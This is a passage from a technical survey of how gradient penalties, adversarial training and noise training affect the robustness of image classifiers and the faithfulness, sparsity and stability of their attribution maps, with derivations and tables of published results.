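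A penalty on the output's gradient would also determine the arbitrary part of the gradient in the simple DNA model described earlier. Among the gradients that fit the data equally well, the one whose four entries average zero has the smallest sum of squares. Subtracting the mean after training gives the same gradient. For photographs too, the penalty favours a small gradient where the data do not determine it.

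### Early results on small images

Ross and Doshi-Velez were the first to argue at length that a gradient penalty might improve both robustness and attribution maps. They suspected that methods such as SmoothGrad could hide a network's real sensitivity to background pixels by averaging away the gradient there. On this view, the need for smoothing indicates a fault in the network.

They used an L2 penalty to train convolutional networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). The penalised networks resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, and resisted them better than adversarially trained networks did when the alterations were large. But they seemed vulnerable to attacks made with access to the penalised network itself, which are harder to resist and are now the standard test.

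Eleven people then looked at adversarial images and named the labels they found most plausible. On the handwritten digits, they named the attack's target digit for 16.4% of the images made to fool the penalised network, compared with 2.0% for the ordinary network. On the house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and 40.0%. They also found the penalised network's mistakes reasonable more often, but these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.07 and 0.08).

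Participants in the study judged altered images, not maps, so their judgements do not show that people find the maps of penalised networks clearer, although the study is sometimes taken as evidence of this. Ross and Doshi-Velez printed input gradients from the different networks side by side and described those of the penalised networks as smoother and more intuitive, but said they could make no quantitative claim. The study did not measure whether the gradients were more faithful.

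Varga and colleagues studied accuracy and did not examine attribution maps. They found that the penalty helps most when data are scarce, as one would expect of regularisation. With 2,000 handwritten digits, the loss-gradient penalty raised test accuracy from 97.0% to 97.6%, and from 97.3% to 98.0% in a network that already used dropout, which switches off random units during training. With 2,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 57.5% with the loss-gradient penalty and to 59.2% with the random-sum penalty. These figures are averages over ten runs. On the full CIFAR-10 training set with ordinary augmentation, the best result with a penalty was 94.1%, compared with 93.7% without one, but each setting was run only once, so the gain is uncertain. Accuracy collapsed when the penalty was too strong.

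An L1 penalty seemed a more natural defence, because an attack that moves every pixel by ε changes an output by at most roughly ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Seck, Loosli and Canu applied one to the gradients of all ten outputs on MNIST in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019). As they raised λ from 0.1 to 50, their best network's accuracy under a one-step attack rose from 23% to 45%, while its clean accuracy stayed above 99%. Another architecture's accuracy under attack rose only from 3% to 6%. They concluded that the penalty helps but does not make a network robust on its own.

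### A strong penalty on ImageNet

Results like these gave gradient penalties a reputation as a poor substitute for adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, overturned it with a plain L1 penalty on the loss gradient. They used ImageNet and a type of transformer called Swin. Starting from a network already trained in the ordinary way, they trained it for another 100 epochs, or passes through the data, on

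0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇ₓL‖₁,

where ε = 4/255 is the size of attack they wanted to resist and σ = 0.225 accounts for the scaling of the pixel values. The network saw no adversarial images in training. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with each colour value allowed to change by 4/255 of its range. The last column gives the correlation between the strength of the map and the strength of the edges in the image, both on a logarithmic scale.

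| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correlation of map with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | −0.45 |
| L1 gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | +0.56 |
| Adversarial, three-step attack | 77.2% | 56.1% | +0.56 |
| Edge alignment | 76.8% | 35.0% | +0.61 |

The penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with slightly higher clean accuracy. For weaker attacks, the gap narrowed to 1.2 points for alterations of 2/255 and 0.4 points for 1/255. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one and a half points. On CIFAR-10, with a smaller network and attacks of 8/255, the penalised network reached 77.7% clean and 39.6% robust accuracy, compared with 69.8% and 42.1% for adversarial training.

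The gradient penalty also required less computation than adversarial training. Ordinary training takes two passes through the network per batch, one forward and one backward. The penalty takes five passes, and adversarial training with a three-step attack takes eight, because each step adds two. Measured times per batch were nearly proportional to these counts, at 0.75 seconds for ordinary training, 1.85 for the penalty and 2.94 for adversarial training.

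Both robust methods lost more than six points of clean accuracy, whereas Varga and colleagues had found small gains. The strength of the penalty probably explains most of the difference. Varga and colleagues chose λ for accuracy, while Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues set it high enough for the network to withstand strong attacks. With this stronger penalty, the average length of the loss gradient on validation images fell from 28.7 to 0.31, the same as after adversarial training.

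The adversarially trained network had more gradient values very close to zero than the network trained with an L1 penalty, although the logistic model suggests that the L1 penalty should produce sparser gradients. Almost all of the difference was in the green colour channel, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues could not establish why. Doubling the penalty on that channel slightly lowered both accuracies.

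### Why the penalty failed with ReLU

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attributed the earlier disappointing results largely to the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. They replaced the ReLUs in a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with GeLU or SiLU, which resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner. After retraining briefly to recover from the change, they trained each version on ImageNet with either the same penalty or adversarial training.

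| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU added one point to the robust accuracy of adversarial training and 23 points to that of the penalty.

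A single unit with output z = v · ReLU(wx + b) shows why. Its input gradient is vw when wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. Changing b has no effect on this gradient until the unit switches on or off, when the gradient jumps. The slope of the penalty with respect to b is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so training can reduce the gradient only by shrinking v and w, which also weakens the output. With a rounded corner, the unit's slope changes gradually with wx + b, so training can also adjust b. Even with ReLU, a penalty on the loss gradient affects b through the error p − y, but not through the unit's slope.

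Varga and colleagues used ReLU networks and noticed the discontinuity, but reported no trouble from it. They guessed that a single update switches few units, so the penalty behaves almost as if it were continuous. That may well be true for mild penalties but not for strong ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the activation functions at only one penalty strength, which does not rule out that a weaker penalty helps ReLU networks. They also found that training could collapse even in smooth networks unless they used an adaptive optimiser, which scales each weight's update separately, and a very low initial learning rate. Earlier failures may therefore have had more than one cause.

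The sharp corners also affect attribution maps. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) attribute the noise in plain gradients to the abrupt transitions of ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels. They argue that methods such as Grad-CAM make the explanation smoother but less faithful, because the smoother map in effect describes a substitute for the network. Smoothing the network itself avoids that particular problem.

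### Pushing gradients towards edges

On ImageNet, the maps of the two robust networks looked alike, and both resembled outline drawings of the image. The ordinary network's gradients were strongest in flat regions, which explains the negative correlation in the table. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues asked whether the resemblance to outlines is only a by-product of robustness or helps to produce it. They dropped the penalty on the gradient's size and instead trained the network so that the gradient of a likely class's logit pointed in the same direction as the image's edge map. They computed the edge map by summing the squares of the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness at each pixel.

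Robust accuracy rose from zero to 35.0%, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved, although the objective did not limit the gradient's size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

Their failed attempts make the conclusion less secure. When they aligned the absolute value of the gradient with the edges, training succeeded and the maps looked like the images, but the network was not robust. It had learned a gradient whose sign flipped rapidly between neighbouring pixels, which the absolute value conceals. Since attribution maps usually display absolute values, someone looking at these maps would have seen clean outlines but not the sign changes.

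Agreement with edges is also weak evidence of what the network uses. The edge map covers the whole photograph, including irrelevant objects, and does not depend on the class. An edge detector's output would correlate perfectly with it without using any network. The study measured robustness and how the gradients looked, but not faithfulness. It includes no deletion test, retraining test or task with a known answer.

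### Between the training points

A longstanding objection is that the penalty applies only at the training examples. A flexible enough network could be flat at every example and change abruptly in between, like a staircase with a training point in the middle of each step. Such a network would keep the penalty low but still be easy to attack, and its attribution map could change completely if the input moved slightly away from a training example.

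Varga and colleagues tested this by training a five-layer network on 100 noisy points from sin(5x), with x between −1 and 1. With a stronger penalty, the learned curve became smoother everywhere, not only at the 100 points. At the best setting, the error on a fine grid of new points fell to a tenth of its unpenalised value. The network was also able to learn a staircase-shaped curve. When they added a second point 0.001 away from each training point, with the same value, it fitted the flat steps. Gradient descent did not reach such a solution with the penalty alone.

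The experiment makes the extreme form of the objection unlikely, but its 100 points on a line of length 2 are only about 0.02 apart on average. Photographs are spread far more thinly through the space of possible images, so there is much more room for the gradient to change between them.

Results from the ImageNet networks support a milder version of the objection. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured gradient size and curvature at steps from clean images towards their adversarial versions. Both were nearly the same in the penalised and adversarially trained networks at the clean images, but clearly higher in the penalised network a short distance away. Under small random changes to the image, the penalised network's loss deviated from a straight line about twice as much as the adversarially trained network's, but roughly 200 times less than the ordinary network's. The penalty therefore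 smooths the loss around an image, but by less than measurements at the clean image suggest.

The gradient can also be penalised at points other than the training images. Seck and colleagues added the penalty at each training image's adversarial example, with mixed results across three architectures. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied it to adversarial images in an adversarially trained network, robust accuracy reached 56.5%, barely above the 56.1% of adversarial training alone. Adding random noise to the images raised the penalised network's robust accuracy from 51.7% to 52.0%. Training on noise is closely related mathematically to penalising the gradient, even when the objective contains no explicit penalty.

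### Faithfulness after a gradient penalty

The penalty could make the input gradient less faithful, because it is smallest when the gradient is zero. Seck and colleagues describe an ideal end to training in which the output is flat at each training image and at its adversarial neighbour. The output would still depend on the digit, since erasing the digit would change it, but the input gradient would be close to zero everywhere. Similarly, the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, but its gradient at x = 2 is zero. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so a viewer would see whatever small gradient remained and might not realise how little of the output it accounts for. Integrated gradients would still capture the rise in output between the baseline and the image, so it is a sensible check on maps from heavily penalised networks.

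Direct tests are scarce. The most informative is still Yang and colleagues' BlockMNIST experiment, in which an input-gradient penalty made the network more robust but barely reduced leakage. The experiment used only one simple dataset, but it is better evidence on this question than visually appealing gradients from ImageNet.

More recent work has focused on stability. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that a squared-gradient penalty made maps harder to disturb but required about four times the usual training compute. They did not test faithfulness.

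Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested a different penalty in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained a ResNet-50 to classify brain tumours in MRI scans, with an added loss that makes the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped scan match the original scan's map after the same flip or crop. The share of the scores inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. The insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and neither change is convincing given standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.07 across the five test groups. A third test, which removes whole regions at a time, gave 0.57 for both networks. A radiologist would probably prefer the maps from the network trained with the added loss, but would have no good reason to think them more faithful.

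## Training on worst-case perturbations

A gradient penalty acts only at the training images, and the penalised ImageNet networks were less smooth a short distance away from them. Adversarial training acts directly on the region around each image by searching for the small change that raises the loss most, then training the network on the changed image. Researchers developed the method for robustness, and its objective does not include attribution maps, but it also makes input gradients sparser. A short calculation shows why for the most common form of the method.

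### The search for the worst perturbation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min–max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Here θ denotes the network's weights, δ the perturbation and ε the most that any one pixel may change. ε limits the L∞ norm of the perturbation, which is its largest absolute entry. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images.

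Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the solution:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, up if its derivative is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Bring any pixel that has moved by more than ε back to the limit. This is the projection.
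5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, up to 40 times in the studies below, and update the weights on the final image.

The fast gradient sign method, an older one-step version, moves every pixel by the full ε. Using 40 steps instead makes each weight update take about 41 times as much computation as in ordinary training.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether a better search would find much worse perturbations by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. PGD therefore probably comes close to the worst perturbation that any gradient-based search can find, although it could miss an isolated peak in the loss.

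### Where the L1 norm comes from

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a small perturbation,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ.

The attacker chooses each δᵢ separately between −ε and ε. The most that pixel i can add is ε|gᵢ|, which it does when δᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ. Adding up the pixels gives

max L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε Σ |gᵢ| = L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁.

With g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.01) and ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and it raises the loss by 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.071. To a first approximation, adversarial training is therefore ordinary training with an L1 penalty of strength ε on the input gradient.

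*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the general rule that the gradient penalty uses the dual of the norm that limits the attack. Limiting the perturbation's L2 norm gives a penalty on the gradient's L2 norm. An L∞ limit gives an L1 penalty, which shrinks small derivatives as strongly as large ones. Training against an L∞ attack therefore favours removing the network's response to a pixel unless that response improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty.

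Random noise changes the loss much less than a worst-case perturbation of the same size, because the effects of its individual changes largely cancel. If all d derivatives are equally large, the worst-case perturbation raises the loss in proportion to d, while random noise typically shifts it in proportion to √d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, so the worst-case effect is about 390 times as large.

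The derivation ignores curvature, which matters more as ε grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient penalties and adversarial training behaved similarly, which suggests the approximation is good at the perturbation sizes they tried. They also found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images. People mostly want maps for new images, so measurements on the training set would exaggerate the benefit.

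### A threshold for weak features

In a one-layer model the worst perturbation has an exact formula. Chalasani and colleagues considered models with weights w, labels y of +1 or −1, and a loss g(−y w·x), where g is convex and never decreases. Logistic regression is one example. The worst perturbation moves each feature by ε against its weight, and the loss becomes

g(ε‖w‖₁ − y w·x).

The L1 norm is inside the loss here, whereas ordinary L1 regularisation adds λ‖w‖₁ outside it.

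Their theorem describes how a training step changes the weights on average. After centring, the strength of feature i is aᵢ, the average of y xᵢ. If a feature is independent of the others within each class and its weight has the correct sign, the average change in the size of that weight is at most a positive number times (aᵢ − ε). A feature weaker than ε therefore loses weight at every step on average, and loses it faster the further aᵢ is below ε. The weight of a feature stronger than ε can keep growing up to a point. The theorem also covers groups of features that depend on each other, but each group must be independent of all other features, a condition that pixels in a photograph rarely satisfy.

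In the two-feature model from the discussion of gradient penalties, the strong feature has a strength of 0.8 and the weak one 0.2. Minimising the adversarial loss gives weights of 2.20 (strong) and 0.41 (weak) for ε = 0, 2.17 and 0.20 for ε = 0.1, and 2.05 and 0 for ε = 0.3. The weak feature's weight is zero once ε exceeds 0.2, whereas the strong feature has lost only 7% of its weight at ε = 0.3.

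Sparse weights also give sparse integrated gradients in these models. Chalasani and colleagues prove that for an output F(x) = A(w·x) and baseline u,

IGᵢ = [F(x) − F(u)] × wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ − uⱼ).

Each feature receives its share of the change in w·x, so a feature with no weight gets a score of zero.

A second theorem connects adversarial training to stability. The adversarial loss exactly equals the ordinary loss plus the largest total of absolute integrated-gradients scores, computed for the loss, between x and any x′ within ε. This follows because integrated gradients always add up to the change in the function, and at the worst perturbation every score has the same sign, so the total of their absolute values is the rise in the loss. The theorem concerns scores computed from x to x′, not the difference between the maps at x and x′. Chalasani and colleagues argue only informally that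 the two are similar, so the theorem is weak support for the claim that adversarial training stabilises maps.

### Sparse weights do not guarantee sparse maps

If sparse weights were the whole explanation, L1 regularisation of the weights should work as well as adversarial training, with far less computation. Chalasani and colleagues compared the two methods using convolutional networks on three image datasets and logistic regression on two tabular datasets. The table shows how much each method raised the Gini index of integrated gradients relative to ordinary training, and how many percentage points of clean accuracy it lost.

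| Dataset | Adversarial: Gini | Adversarial: accuracy lost | L1 on weights: Gini | L1 on weights: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +0.06 | 0.8 | +0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion MNIST | +0.06 | 4.7 | +0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.081 | 0.57 | +0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushrooms (edible or not) | +0.06 | 2.5 | +0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spambase (spam or not) | +0.17 | 0.9 | +0.15 | 0.1 |

The two methods perform about equally well for logistic regression, where the gradient is proportional to the weights. In the deep networks, adversarial training performs much better. The derivative of a deep network's output with respect to a pixel is a sum of products of weights along a huge number of paths. Adversarial training acts directly on this sum, which can stay large even when most individual weights are zero.

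On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the adversarially trained networks also took four times as many training steps, which might account for part of the difference. On CIFAR-10, where both kinds of network took 70,000 steps, adversarial training still gave nearly four times the gain in sparsity for less than half the loss of accuracy. The CIFAR-10 attack could change each colour value by only one level out of 255. The study did not test whether the sparser maps were more faithful.

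### Does the shape of the limit matter in deep networks?

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. Their theorem covers a method closely related to adversarial training, combined with weight decay, which penalises squared weights. As the numbers of examples and units grow without bound, and ε and the weight decay shrink towards zero in proportion, the trained network approaches a classifier with the lowest possible loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, it has the smallest combination of the average L1 norm of its input gradient and a measure of its complexity.

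The theorem explains less than this suggests, because it assumes that the data have positive density throughout the input region. Under that assumption, only one classifier is optimal for the usual logarithmic loss. For some other losses, the choice between optimal classifiers matters at inputs where both classes are equally likely. The assumption also excludes data that occupy only a thin slice of the input space, which is the case that makes input gradients arbitrary in practice.

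Lunk and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several perturbation limits and five random starts for each, and examined existing ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. Even small limits made the gradients sparser, while clean accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. One of their measures, the share of derivatives below a fixed threshold, would also rise if all gradients shrank. They therefore also computed the Hoyer index, which depends on the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm and so ignores overall scale. The index rose with the limit under L∞ attacks, but neither L2 attacks nor stronger weight decay raised it. The dual-norm calculation predicts this pattern, which a general tendency of robust networks towards sparse gradients would not explain.

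### Choosing the attack to shape the map

The same reasoning works in reverse. Someone who wants maps with a particular structure can look for the attack that produces the corresponding penalty. Gong, Dou and Farnia developed this idea in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*. In place of a fixed limit, they subtract a charge h(δ) from the attacker's gain. To first order, the training loss becomes

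L(x, y) + max over δ of [g·δ − h(δ)] = L(x, y) + h*(g),

where h* is the Fenchel conjugate of h. For a single pixel with charge δ²/(4c), the best perturbation is 2cg and the attacker's net gain is cg², so a squared charge on the perturbation becomes a squared penalty on the gradient. Starting from the penalty they want, they find the matching charge in the same way.

| Aim | Limit or charge on the perturbation | Penalty on the gradient |
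|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Each pixel may change by at most ε | ε × sum of absolute derivatives |
| Group sparsity | The change within each patch may have a length of at most ε | ε × sum of the gradient's lengths in the patches |
| Elastic net | Changes up to ε₁ are free, and the charge then grows with the square of the excess | ε₁ × sum of absolute derivatives + ε₂ × sum of squared derivatives |
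| Agreement with human attention | Squared changes, charged more where experts look | Squared derivatives, weighted more where experts do not look |

The group version should keep or drop whole patches, giving connected regions instead of scattered dots. The elastic net's squared term should make the choice of pixels less erratic. Gong and colleagues trained an EfficientNet, a compact convolutional network, on the ten classes of ImageNette, using a single attack step. The table gives some of their results, with DiffROAR in percentage points, averaged over nine shares of pixels and three random starts.

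| Training | Gini index | DiffROAR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.465 | 1.81 | 89.0% |
| Sparsity, ε = 0.01 | 0.567 | 2.95 | 90.5% |
| Sparsity, ε = 0.05 | 0.620 | 2.12 | 84.1% |
| Sparsity, ε = 0.10 | 0.655 | 1.97 | 78.9% |
| Group sparsity, ε = 0.10 | 0.501 | 2.57 | 86.8% |
| Group sparsity, ε = 1.00 | 0.527 | 0.40 | 83.8% |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 0.574 | 3.24 | 87.7% |
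| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.05, ε₂ = 0.05 | 0.618 | 2.11 | 84.7% |

The weakest sparsity setting raised the Gini index by 0.10 and slightly improved accuracy. Stronger settings made the maps sparser, but DiffROAR fell back almost to its starting value and accuracy dropped by up to ten points. The sparsest maps were therefore not the best at picking out informative pixels. However, the DiffROAR differences are only about one point, and the outline of the removed pixels can affect retrained networks by more than that. The group version's low Gini index does not mean it failed, because the index ignores where the high scores lie.

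When Gong and colleagues used seven attack steps instead of one, maps from the sparsity version became less sparse, while those from the elastic net version became sparser. Yang and colleagues had found on BlockMNIST that a multi-step attack reduced leakage much more than a one-step attack. Choosing the number of steps by sparsity alone might therefore favour a network whose maps more often highlight the irrelevant block.

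Gong and colleagues also tried adding the gradient penalties directly to the loss. The resulting maps lacked the desired structure, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced such failures to ReLU, but ReLU cannot be the cause here because the EfficientNet that Gong and colleagues trained uses SiLU, a smooth activation. The evidence is a few printed maps, and a different penalty strength or learning rate might have changed the outcome.

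### Measurements with a known answer, and with experts' gaze

Gong and colleagues also trained on artificial images in which they knew which pixels distinguish the classes and which only show where the object is. When only the distinguishing pixels counted as correct, the sparsity version raised the share of these that the map highlighted from 44% to 65%, and the share of highlighted pixels that were correct from 16% to 31%. When they scored the location pixels as a separate category, both shares fell slightly. Adversarial training had also suppressed the location pixels, so whether it improved the maps depends on whether a good map should include them. The reference map shows which pixels determine the label, which may not be the pixels that each network uses.

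Stability improved more clearly. Gong and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts and replaced about a tenth of the training images for one of each pair. The two networks' maps for the same image agreed much better after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and the elastic net did best. This matters to anyone who periodically retrains a model, because they can learn little about the data from an explanation that changes with the random start.

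To bring the network's maps closer to human attention, they used bird photographs and records of where experts had looked when identifying the species. The strongest setting raised the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the network's map and in the gaze map from 33% to 51%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. An unweighted L2 version left the overlap at 32%, so the gain came from the gaze data. In practice, they also departed from the theory. They perturbed the pixels that experts had looked at most so as to lower the loss, which rewards large gradients at those pixels. The higher overlap shows that the training achieved its target, but it is not independent evidence that the maps are faithful.

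One argument for all these variants is that the map needs no editing. Gong and colleagues found that zeroing the low scores in an ordinary network's map can make it much less faithful. Removing the 100 parts of the image ranked highest by the edited map lowered the network's output 36% less than removing those ranked highest by the unedited map. They say adversarial training preserves fidelity because the map is still the plain gradient. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show how well the plain gradient describes the new network.

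### Relative output stability

Bhusal and colleagues looked for side effects, and found one with a measure from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. Earlier measures compared the change in the map with the change in the input. Agarwal and colleagues objected that a map ought to change when the network's behaviour does, even if the input has barely moved. Relative output stability therefore uses the change in the logits:

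ROS(x) = max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, c).

Here e is the map, h is the list of logits and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The first division is done score by score. The maximum is taken over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and a higher value means a less stable map.

Bhusal and colleagues trained each network in three ways: ordinarily, adversarially with PGD, and adversarially with an extra smoothing block. These are their results for input gradients. ROAD here is the average drop in the network's output over the removal steps, so higher is better.

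| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gini | ROS | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | With smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
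| | With smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | With smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training worsened relative output stability on all three datasets, including for integrated gradients. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that it makes explanations fluctuate even when the logits hardly change. Part of the effect may come from the formula, which divides by the change in logits and so makes robust networks look worse, because their logits change less. The numerator also uses percentage changes in individual scores, which can be large when scores are near zero, as many are in a sparse map. The numerator is 0.22 for a map that changes from (1, 0.5) to (1.1, 0.6), but 2.0 for a sparser map that changes from (1, 0.01) to (1.1, 0.03), although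 the sparser map's scores move less. Agarwal and colleagues designed the measure to compare attribution methods on one network, where at least the logits are the same for every method.

Bhusal and colleagues found the opposite when they compared the maps as pictures. On every dataset, the structural similarity between maps from before and after adding random noise to the images was higher after adversarial training. This measure is probably more relevant to someone who looks at the maps on a screen.

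### The accuracy cost in these experiments

The accuracy losses in the table are large compared with those in other studies. On CIFAR-10, the Gini index of integrated gradients rose by 0.10, from 0.61 to 0.71, while accuracy fell by 10.4 points. Chalasani and colleagues had raised the index by 0.08 with a loss of only 0.6 points, using a similar network and a much smaller perturbation limit. Bhusal and colleagues give their own limit as 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255. A robust accuracy of 54% would be surprisingly high for perturbations of that size, given that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 42% against changes of 8 levels. The limit may therefore refer to a different pixel scale, or the test attack may have been weaker.

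In Bhusal and colleagues' experiment on ImageNette, accuracy fell by 25.5 points and the Gini index rose by just 0.02, although perturbations were limited to a single level. The network also stayed easy to attack, with 12% robust accuracy. With a limit below one level on the same dataset, Gong and colleagues raised the Gini index by 0.10 and lost no accuracy. A loss of 25 points is therefore unlikely to be normal for so small a perturbation, and may reflect the particular network and training procedure that Bhusal and colleagues used. Lunk and colleagues' results also suggest that a small limit can achieve a good part of the sparsity with little loss of accuracy.

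### Smoothing the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues' remedy for the lost stability is a small block placed after the first convolutional or residual block of the network. If A is the stack of feature maps, the new block outputs

A + Conv₁ₓ₁(G(A)).

G blurs each feature map with a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter, and the 1 by 1 convolution learns to mix the blurred maps. Sharp fluctuations between neighbouring positions in the feature maps pass back into the input gradient, so damping them should make the gradient change more gradually. The block adds the blurred maps to the originals, so the network can still use fine detail.

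The block reversed about two thirds of the rise in relative output stability on Fashion MNIST and most of it on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10, where the value went from 2.55 to 2.54. Sparsity hardly changed. Accuracy stayed about the same on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the block lowered it by another four points on ImageNette. Maps also became more similar under noise, most clearly on ImageNette.

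Results for other filters were less consistent. On Fashion MNIST, a median filter lowered the value for input gradients to 10.01, better than ordinary training, but raised the value for integrated gradients from 9.19 to 11.94. The smoothed CIFAR-10 network's value for integrated gradients is 4.36 in one of the paper's tables and 4.16 in another. That discrepancy is almost as large as the effect of adversarial training, which raised the value from 4.25 to 4.48. Repeated training runs are needed to confirm differences of this size.

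The ROAD scores are consistent with faithfulness staying about the same. For integrated gradients, adversarial training raised the score from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.33 to 0.40 on ImageNette, and lowered it from 0.32 to 0.31 on Fashion MNIST. Smoothing then left it unchanged on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 0.02 to 0.03 on the other two datasets. These comparisons are between different networks, which may react differently to filled-in pixels. The choice of attribution method mattered more than the training. On every dataset, integrated gradients on the ordinary network scored higher than input gradients on any of the three networks, with no retraining or loss of accuracy.

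### What people made of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also showed input-gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated 60 maps, made by the three networks for 20 images from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The students did not know which network had produced each map.

| Training | The map is sufficient to understand the decision | I trust the classification | Chosen as most comprehensible |
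|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| With smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Students often called the ordinary maps too noisy and the adversarial ones sharper but incomplete. They clearly preferred cleaner maps, although even the best average rating was only slightly above the neutral point of 3. Smoothing improved sufficiency much more than trust.

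These ratings cannot show that the maps are correct, because the students could not know what each network had used. They might have rated an edge detector's outline of the object highly too, but the study did not include that control. The ratings also do not show that the students' trust was justified. Adversarial training raised the average trust rating by half, while the networks' error rate on clean images roughly doubled on both datasets. Cleaner maps could therefore make people more confident in a less accurate system. A better test would ask people to use the maps to predict the network's answers on altered images, or to spot its mistakes.

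## Training with random noise

Training can perturb its inputs at random instead of searching for the worst perturbation. Each time it uses an example x, it adds new Gaussian noise ε, drawn independently for each feature with standard deviation σ, and keeps the label. This needs no attack and no second derivatives, so a training step takes about as much compute as an ordinary one. Engineers have long used noise to improve accuracy on new examples. It should also affect attribution maps, because small noise has nearly the same effect as an L2 penalty on the input gradient.

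### From noise to a gradient penalty

Suppose a network has a single output f(x) and trains on the squared error (f(x) − y)². Let g be the input gradient of f and H the matrix of its second derivatives. For small noise,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε.

Putting this into the squared error and dropping everything beyond second order in ε gives

(f − y)² + 2(f − y) g·ε + (f − y) εᵀHε + (g·ε)².

The next step is to average over the noise. Each εᵢ averages zero, so the second term disappears. The product εᵢεⱼ averages σ² if i = j and zero otherwise, so (g·ε)² becomes σ² times the sum of the squared derivatives, and εᵀHε becomes σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of H, written tr H. The result is

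average loss ≈ (f − y)² + σ²‖g‖₂² + σ²(f − y) tr H.

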